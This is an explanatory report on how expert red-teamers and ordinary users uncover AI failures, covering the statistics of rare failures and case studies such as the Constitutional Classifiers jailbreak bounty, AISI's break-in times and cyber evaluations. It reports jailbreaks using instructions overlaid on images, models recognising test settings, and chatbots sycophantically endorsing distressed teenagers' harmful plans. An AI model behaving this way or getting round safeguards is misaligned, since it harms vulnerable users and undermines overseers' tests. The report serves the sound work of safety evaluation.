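# Expert red-teamers and ordinary users as sources of evidence about AI failures

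## Who finds AI failures, and what each group is asked to do

Companies that build chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems learn how their products fail from two groups of people, who tend to find different faults. Before a release, skilled testers try to make the system misbehave. The best-known form of this testing is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system produce harmful or forbidden behaviour so that the developer can fix it. After the release, members of the public use the system for work, study, advice or company, and some run into faults that no tester found.

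*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical piece of red-team work at Microsoft, a test of a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when testers sent a picture with malicious instructions laid over it. Anyone can see this fault by reading a single reply.

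A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night for a month may get kind, sensible replies each time and still end up seeing less of their friends. Nobody would find this pattern by reading the replies one at a time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with real people, even after the researchers accounted for where each person had started. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and participants chose how long to talk, so the talking may have made people lonelier, or people who were growing lonelier may have talked more.

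### Skill, intent and situation

The phrase "expert versus ordinary user" combines differences in skill (what the person knows), intent (whether they are trying to break the system or to use it) and situation (a paid session on a fresh account, or months of real life with something at stake). The Microsoft tester and the lonely user differ in all three, so it is hard to say which matters, but other cases separate these differences.

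Experts can find failures without trying to defeat a safeguard. For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), Clark, who works at Boston University's medical school, posed as three fictional teenagers in distress and talked to ten chatbots for 15 to 30 minutes at a time. Each teenager asked every bot to approve two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. The bots explicitly endorsed the idea in 19 of the 60 requests. Clark pressed each bot for a clear answer and praised it for being supportive, which a real teenager might or might not do, but he used no tricks to get around a filter.

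Newer chatbots may do better on part of this, since *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports significant improvement in how chatbots answer explicit statements of suicidal intent. But the chatbots Clark tested already coped with explicit statements. Three of them missed a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", and recognising that requires a different kind of improvement.

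Hobbyist jailbreakers deliberately try to make models fail, often without formal credentials. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models (the programs that generate chatbots' text) in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Their jobs ranged from associate professor and distinguished engineer to inventory work at a weed farm. Few companies had a formal red team for language models at the time, and these people were mostly motivated by curiosity and fun. Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, so people can attack a model without meaning harm.

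Some people provide evidence about AI failures without the skill or intent to find them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The work filled 39 four-hour sessions. About half the participants could use leading AI models, while the others had only the internet. The participants were not trying to make a chatbot fail and had no purpose of their own in the laboratory. The researchers were looking for a failure, in this case a model that helps beginners too well.

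Testers' intent is also harder to classify because they play roles. Microsoft's red team emulates both scammers and people with no hostile purpose. In one exercise, its testers probed the system by holding long conversations in the role of a user with depressive thoughts or an intent to self-harm.

Researchers have more difficulty reproducing a user's situation. In *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, researchers submitted standardised patient prompts to GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.6 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao, each in a new conversation, and judged the first complete reply. This method can show how a chatbot responds at first contact, but not what happens in the third week of use. The trial by Fang and colleagues lasted a month, but its participants came through an online recruitment service and received $100 each, according to *Investigating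 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They talked to the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely over the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial doesn't cover people who turn to a chatbot for hours every night.

### What counts as red teaming

The term "red-teaming" causes some of the confusion. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) trace it to the US military, which assigned some of its own members to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer-security teams took over the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies took it from them. Gillespie and colleagues think its meaning in AI is still fuzzy.

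Some organisations use the term "red teaming" very broadly. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, covers deliberate misuse and attempts to bypass filters, but also "ordinary use", in which testers enter innocent prompts to see whether anything harmful comes back. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises companies to recruit some red-teamers who are ordinary users and had no part in building the product. Recruiting such people is sensible, but a definition this broad is less useful because nearly any test then counts as red teaming.

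In this report, red teaming means only the deliberate attempt to make a system behave badly. An expert tester is anyone a developer chooses for their skill or subject knowledge to probe a system before release, whether or not they attack it. An ordinary user is someone who uses the system for their own purposes and has not been asked to look for faults. In field testing, researchers recruit people and watch them use a system for realistic tasks, without asking them to break it.

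Even in the narrow sense, red-teamers all set out to make models fail, but their skill varies widely. Some are salaried employees, who know how the models work but may not be free to refuse the task or to speak publicly about what they find. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in about 50 outside specialists who each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, apparently at around $100 an hour, by Ofcom's account. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour and, Gillespie and colleagues report, told them to "make the AI behave badly". At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children, attacked the largest language models.

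### The usual order of evidence

Developers tend to gather evidence about a new model in a fairly regular order, much as OpenAI describes for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They start with offline evaluation, running a fixed set of test prompts on the model before any user sees it. Ofcom describes one such set from the industry group ML Commons, which had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm and used a second program to score the answers. Because every model gets the same prompts, anyone can compare the scores. However, a fixed list covers only the harms its writers thought of.

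Next, expert testers talk to the model and judge how it behaves, and red-teamers attack it. If the results look acceptable, the developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. (Ofcom uses the same term for a different method, in which paid reviewers compare two answers side by side and pick the better one.) Wider release follows, which adds evidence from conversation logs (stored records of what users and the system said to each other), user reports, random spot checks of live replies, press stories, complaints and sometimes lawsuits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the tracking and analysis of this material post-deployment monitoring.

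The order makes sense for limiting harm, because the cheap, repeatable checks come before the public uses the system. But it has a blind spot, because nobody in the early steps uses the system for a month, and when real users arrive in the A/B test, the developer mainly sees their average thumbs-up ratings and usage. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test setting from real deployment, so the early steps could fail to detect a dangerous capability before release.

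### Three classes of failure

For weighing evidence, it is more useful to sort AI failures by who can notice them than by where the harm comes from. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by the source of harm, dividing them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Red-teamers are well suited to finding jailbreaks, which takes persistence and deliberate effort but not always technical training. When the social media company Snap paid outside hackers for each flaw they found in its image tools, a member of its AI safety team was surprised that many of them knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity. Jailbreaks are also easy to report, since a developer can read the input and output and try the input again.

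A capability hazard is a dangerous thing a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone has used it that way. It is separate from a jailbreak, though the two interact. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need testing for that risk, even if its safeguards are easy to bypass. Hong and colleagues ran an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. To isolate capability, they used models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

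In that trial, 4 of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to substantial help. Similar models had beaten human experts on written biology tests, but in the trial's DNA-cloning task the models often gave novices wrong sequences and reagents, and participants who used them requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have come out since, but the trial is still a reason to treat a model's test score, an expert's success with it and a novice's success with it as separate quantities.

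The last class covers harms to people who are not trying to provoke a failure. Some are immediate, as when Google's AI search summaries told users that eating rocks can be healthy. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when a well-meaning user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts the same words, yet they say most safety research assumes an attacker. Other harms in this class build up over a long conversation or many conversations, with no single reply that looks alarming. One cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Clark saw a short version of this when several bots raised concerns about a teenager's plan, then endorsed it under pressure.

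An expert told Ofcom in an interview that firms are less likely to act on a vulnerability that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users seldom continue that long. This is a fair way to set priorities for jailbreaks, but it seems a poor one for companionship and personal advice, where the people most at risk are likely to be those who have long conversations.

### Discovery and prevalence

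One good example is enough to discover a failure. Measuring how often it occurs in actual use, for example per 100,000 conversations, also requires counting the conversations in which nothing went wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that some red teaming aims mainly to produce examples of bad behaviour and much less to quantify it. Microsoft's planning guide warns readers not to "interpret specific examples as a metric for the pervasiveness of that harm". Once Microsoft's red team finds an issue, a separate measurement team evaluates how much of a threat it is.

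Red-team results often do come with a percentage attached, and it is easy to misread. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that produced the harm in question. Clark's 19 out of 60 is a similar figure, a rate over requests that he composed himself. Neither gives the share of real conversations that go wrong, which depends on two quantities:

prevalence = (share of conversations of a given kind) × (failure rate within that kind)

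The overall prevalence of failures is the sum, over every kind of conversation, of that kind's share of use multiplied by its failure rate. In an invented example, a jailbreak works 40% of the time, but only one conversation in a million includes an attempt, so its prevalence is 0.04 per 100,000 conversations. The same model gives harmful advice in 1% of conversations about users' relationships, which make up 5% of all conversations. That is 50 failures per 100,000, more than a thousand times as many, although a test would show a failure rate forty times lower. Testers can estimate the failure rate within a kind of conversation if they imitate it well, but only records of real use can show how common that kind is.

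How often a failure occurs matters less when a single instance could do enormous damage. A model that could help a beginner build a weapon would worry a developer even if almost nobody asked it to. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 simply because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Cumulative harm, such as growing loneliness, is hard to trace to a chatbot from one user's story, because some people grow lonelier in any given month with no chatbot involved. An investigator needs many such users and a comparison group.

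## What a test can show about a rare failure: the probability argument

A rare failure can be easy to find even when its frequency is hard to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one kind of medical question, and this happens in one of every 100,000 real conversations. A tester who suspects that kind of question can try ten versions of it and may get the harmful answer within minutes. An evaluator who draws 1,000 real conversations at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once. The tester's result doesn't show how common the failure is, and measuring that would take a far larger random sample.

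A representative test samples each kind of conversation as often as it occurs in real use, so the share that goes wrong is a direct estimate of prevalence. In a targeted test, the red-teamer picks conversations that seem likely to fail, so the share that goes wrong depends on those choices. To convert that share into a prevalence, the red-teamer would need to know how much more often they tried each kind of conversation than users do, which they almost never know.

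Automating the search for failures does not help estimate how likely they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that programs that search for bad prompts find extreme failures, but that the search "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation".

### What a clean result rules out

Representative tests for serious failures often find none. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that "zero is not a rate". In their main example, a developer trains a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens securely. A careless comparison can leak information about the secret through its running time. Typically, neither the original model nor the retrained one produces a careless comparison in 2,000 attempts, so the developer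 cannot tell whether the training helped.

A clean result does set an upper limit on the failure rate. Call the true rate p. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is:

chance of a clean test = (1 − p)^n

The next step is to find the rate at which a clean test would be a surprise. By convention, that means a result with only a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves:

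p ≈ 3/n

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, if n independent, representative trials produce no failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a set of n trials would produce no failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed none of the misbehaviour under test in 2,800 runs. The same rule gives an upper limit of about one in 930. Readers cannot calculate a limit from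 a report of "0.0%" that omits the number of trials.

A failure rate within these limits can still affect many people when a chatbot is as widely used as the largest ones. If a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and a failure affects one in 100,000 of them each week, it affects 12,000 people a week. The table gives the number of clean trials a developer would need to rule out failures at different rates.

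| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | People affected per week among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,200 |

Each trial here has to stand for one user's whole week, which may include many conversations.

Real tests usually support a weaker limit than 3/n, partly because their trials are seldom independent. Benchmark writers often produce families of reworded prompts, and a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150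 independent ones.

Someone also has to notice the failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that their audit would reliably pick up a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. These assumptions gave a limit of about 0.003%, nearly seven times the limit of about 0.0004% that the rule of three would have given.

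The rule also fails if the trials do not represent real use. Finding no failures on prompts drawn one way puts no limit on the failure rate for prompts drawn another way. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be a better match for what real attackers type.

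### How much a result should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer how far a result should change their view of whether a model is safe. The tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two rival hypotheses predict the same result:

likelihood ratio = (chance of this result if the model is unsafe) ÷ (chance of this result if the model is safe)

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Kaur also expresses the ratio in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds.

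In Kaur's main example, an unsafe model gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.05%. The unsafe model has a 59% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and the safe model has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is therefore 0.77, or 0.375 bits of evidence that the model is safe. If the model starts with a 50% chance of being unsafe, passing all 520 prompts lowers that chance only to about 44%. One harmful reply among the 520 would give a ratio of 1.54 and raise the chance to about 61%, so a single failure wouldn't settle whether the model is unsafe either.

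The algebra is correct, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new. The conclusion depends strongly on the failure rate. If the unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure favour the safe model by almost 14 to 1. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common harms and that critics who call them worthless are overcorrecting. If the safe model always fails half as often as the unsafe one, shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1%, about 4,600 when it is 0.1%, and about 460,000 when it is 0.001%.

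Kaur adds that when harm is common, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true but easy to misread. An unsafe model with a 1% failure rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer model, though weaker evidence than no failures.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one should ask for a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

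The same calculation works for a skilled attack, where a single clean result can be much stronger evidence. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The chance that such a campaign finds nothing is 10% if the model is unsafe and 90% if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is one ninth, or 3.17 bits, about as much evidence as a clean run of 4,400 prompts provides in the 0.1% example. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%.

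If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and also against 90% of safe ones, a clean run is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the run provides no bits of evidence. With success rates of 90% and 85%, five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits in total, less than a single clean campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. This is one reason an attack success rate on its own is a poor measure.

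These campaign rates are illustrations, since Kaur did not measure them for any real red team. To measure the 90%, a company would have to run the campaign many times against a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The 10% is harder to measure, because that requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe.

Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different tester to start again without the first tester's notes. If the model recognises that it is under test and behaves better, testers' real success rate against unsafe models is lower than the rate measured on the reference model, so a campaign that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety.

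### Estimating rare failures from small tests

Several research groups have tried to avoid needing samples as large as those in the table. Most of their methods rely on a chatbot's replies being partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply the first time may still get an unsafe one once in a thousand tries.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) showed that checking one reply per request can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

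An AI judge scored the replies, and at this scale even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with fewer samples by using importance sampling, which corrects for the bias of a targeted test. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this altered version, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the real model was to produce it compared with the altered one. A reply that is 1,000 times likelier from the altered model than from the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure. The results matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. A human red-teamer cannot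 apply the same correction, because nobody can calculate how much likelier a given message is to come from the red-teamer than from the public.

Other groups have made this kind of estimate for much rarer events, though on small models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model to produce the rare event and applied the same kind of weighting. They checked the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For the rarest events on GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates were within roughly a factor of 16 of the true probability. The only other model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters.

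Reichherzer and colleagues start with a safety-trained model and reverse the effect of the training, continuing past the original model until the failure is common enough to measure with few samples. They then extrapolate back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000.

All three methods need access to a model's internal workings or its exact word probabilities, which outsiders lack for most commercial chatbots. They also mostly hold the prompt fixed, although small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from less than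 one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when users ask for the same thing in other words.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event through a chain of less rare ones, without access to the model's internals. For extremely long replies, for example, they might find the prompts that give the longest tenth of replies, search near those prompts for the longest tenth again, and so on. Three such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a thousand. They ran this on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the probabilities apply to prompts generated by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

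The most direct attempt to forecast failures in deployment from a small test is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

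To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly on a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to find the score that only one query in, say, 90,000 should exceed.

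They tested this on queries in which an AI model tried to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some missed badly, but the average absolute error stayed below 0.02.

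The choice of curve made a large difference. Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of fitting a line to the worst ten. When they forecast how many queries would cross a danger threshold, the straight-line method was off by less than a factor of ten on average, while the log-normal method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. A developer with only the small test cannot check which curve is right.

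This is good evidence that extrapolation can work over a hundredfold increase in queries when the larger set resembles the smaller one. It is much weaker evidence about deployment. An AI model wrote the queries, and in the main experiments the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of every harmful answer. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000 or tested what happens when users' queries differ from those in the test set. One message each from 1.2 billion people would be more than 10,000 times as many queries as the largest set in the worst-query forecasts. Williams and colleagues have checked forecasts against real ChatGPT traffic by replaying conversations through a new model, but they note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

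### Harms that more trials of the same kind will miss

Larger samples and better extrapolation can't reveal a harm that the test has no way of producing. For example, a developer who tests a chatbot in 20-turn sessions can't find out whether it begins to reinforce users' delusions only after turn 100. Every session will be free of this harm whether the model is safe or unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for one clean session and still 1 for a million. After a million clean sessions, the rule of three would correctly put the failure rate in 20-turn sessions below three in a million, but that bound wouldn't apply to longer sessions.

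The developer could run 200-turn sessions instead, but somebody has to write the user's side. A tester following a script may not react as a distressed person would, and the user's reactions are part of how such a harm develops. Testing only the next reply in a real conversation has a similar weakness, because the new model did not influence what the user said earlier.

A harm can also occur during a test but barely change the average result. Suppose a new version of a chatbot harms 0.1% of its users, and the developer compares approval rates in an A/B test with 100,000 users on each version. Even if every harmed user would have approved of the old version and disapproves of the new one, the approval rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

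Chance alone produces bigger differences than that. When about half of users approve, the standard error of the difference between the two groups, which measures how much it typically varies by luck, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

The harm's largest possible effect is less than half of this. Among 1.2 billion users, the same 0.1% would be 1.2 million people.

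A bigger A/B test would shrink the standard error, and with about 4 million users on each version, the developer would have a good chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 points. But the test would still measure only average approval. If approval rose by 0.2 points among the other 99.9% of users, overall approval would rise by about 0.1 points despite the harm, and adding users would only make the developer more certain of the improvement. Some harmed users may also approve of the replies that harm them, for instance if the chatbot flatters them, and then their ratings would not fall.

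The developer would do better to look at the affected group separately. About 100 of the 100,000 users on the new version would belong to it, and a fall in approval from 50% to zero among those 100 would be unmistakable. But the developer would have to know beforehand which users to single out.

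## What skilled adversarial testers find

A developer who wants to know whether anyone can talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a chemical weapon will learn almost nothing from ordinary conversations. Very few users ask, and those who ask casually usually get a refusal. The developer needs people who will keep attacking after dozens of refusals and then report what worked instead of using it.

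Developers worry most about jailbreaks that work repeatedly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and draws out detailed harmful answers. A beginner trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a single answer would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would in effect remove the model's safeguards.

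### Paying people to break a safeguard

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a safeguard against universal jailbreaks and paid outsiders to try to defeat it. The safeguard consists of two extra models, called classifiers, that screen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One checks what the user types, and the other checks Claude's reply as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that another model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

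The company recruited attackers through HackerOne, a firm that runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and an older Claude model helped with selection by grading most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. By their own account, most of those invited had attacked language models before, and a fair number hunted for flaws full time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

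The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. It also gave participants more help than a real attacker would get by describing the system's design, telling them which of their answers had counted as successes and, for most of the programme, letting them revise a report once.

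Anthropic says the programme lasted two months and took more than 3,000 hours of work, a figure at the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the logs against hours that some participants reported themselves, which people may overstate, so the true total could be lower.

The participants submitted 113 reports. An AI grader compared each answer with the answers of a model without safety training. Under the looser of two standards, an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's answers. Nine reports met this standard on more than six of the ten questions, but none met it on all ten. Under the stricter standard, an answer had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's. No report met this standard on more than five questions, though the most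 successful participant met it on six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues argue that six out of ten matters less than it seems, because making a weapon takes many steps in sequence. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer their own version of this model only as an illustration. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and an attacker could fill some of the gaps from textbooks.

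The attackers also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from an error in how Anthropic had installed the system, which let some text reach participants after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed this error. Attackers found that the grader was easier to fool than the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring answers contained the technical terms the grader checked for but no usable instructions, so the scores probably overstate how much dangerous help the participants obtained.

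However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product. People trying to extract weapons instructions had no reason to report the fault, since they don't care whether the system also refuses to help students with chemistry homework. Anthropic could see the problem only by running the classifiers on ordinary conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers against chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, even though the attempts included methods absent from the classifiers' training. They raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

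### The public demonstration and later safeguards

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. The Decoder, a news site, reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total and sent 300,000 messages. Nobody had yet found one method that worked on every level. Four of the 339 active participants eventually passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

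This result is compatible with the bounty programme, in which all 183 participants failed to find a universal jailbreak. If one attacker in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, the chance that 183 such attackers all fail is (1 − 1/339)^183, or about 58%. This comparison is rough because the questions and the participants differed, and a few gifted attackers probably account for most of the chance of success.

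*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. Its first stage uses little compute to check all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The paper reports that red-teamers attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions that matched the detail of an undefended model's. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

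The newer system's clearest improvement over the 2025 prototype is therefore that it burdens ordinary users less. Its resistance to attackers is harder to compare, because its 1,700 hours of testing were less than half the estimated effort in the bounty programme, and attackers may have become more skilled in the meantime. However, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the testers who attacked various versions of the newer system included specialists from government institutes in Britain and the United States.

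### How long a break-in takes

One of those institutes is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of this testing. AISI's attackers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The information they extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

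Since the experts always got past the safeguards, AISI measured how long they took. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On the later one, experts needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

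Knowing how long testers took to break in is more useful to a developer than knowing only whether they did, because it gives a rough idea of which attackers the safeguard would stop. Seven hours of expert work would deter a curious teenager, but hardly a well-funded group. The ratio of 40 is rough because it comes from a single test of each system.

The seven hours were spent inventing the attack, and copying it takes much less time, as the 10-minute case shows for a published method. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat provides that much protection only until the method gets out or the developer blocks it. This is the practical reason to have experts find such attacks before a release, when they can report them privately.

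Safeguards are also uneven within a single company's products. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) reports that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company's strong result for biology therefore shows little about its safeguards against fraud or stalking, for instance. Davies also reports that open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

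Developers cannot count on more capable models to resist attack better. AISI compared models' scores on a standard test of scientific reasoning with their resistance in a public attack competition and found almost no relationship, with differences in capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Safeguards seem to improve mainly when a company puts effort into them, so someone has to attack each new system to find out how well it resists.

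### Dangerous abilities that everyday chat does not reveal

The case for expert testing is even stronger for capability hazards. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated company network that AISI built, along with a 32-step attack on it. The attack runs from first scouting the network to taking complete control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

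Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in AISI's tests.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, on which the earlier version had got stuck, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first attack in 3 of 10.

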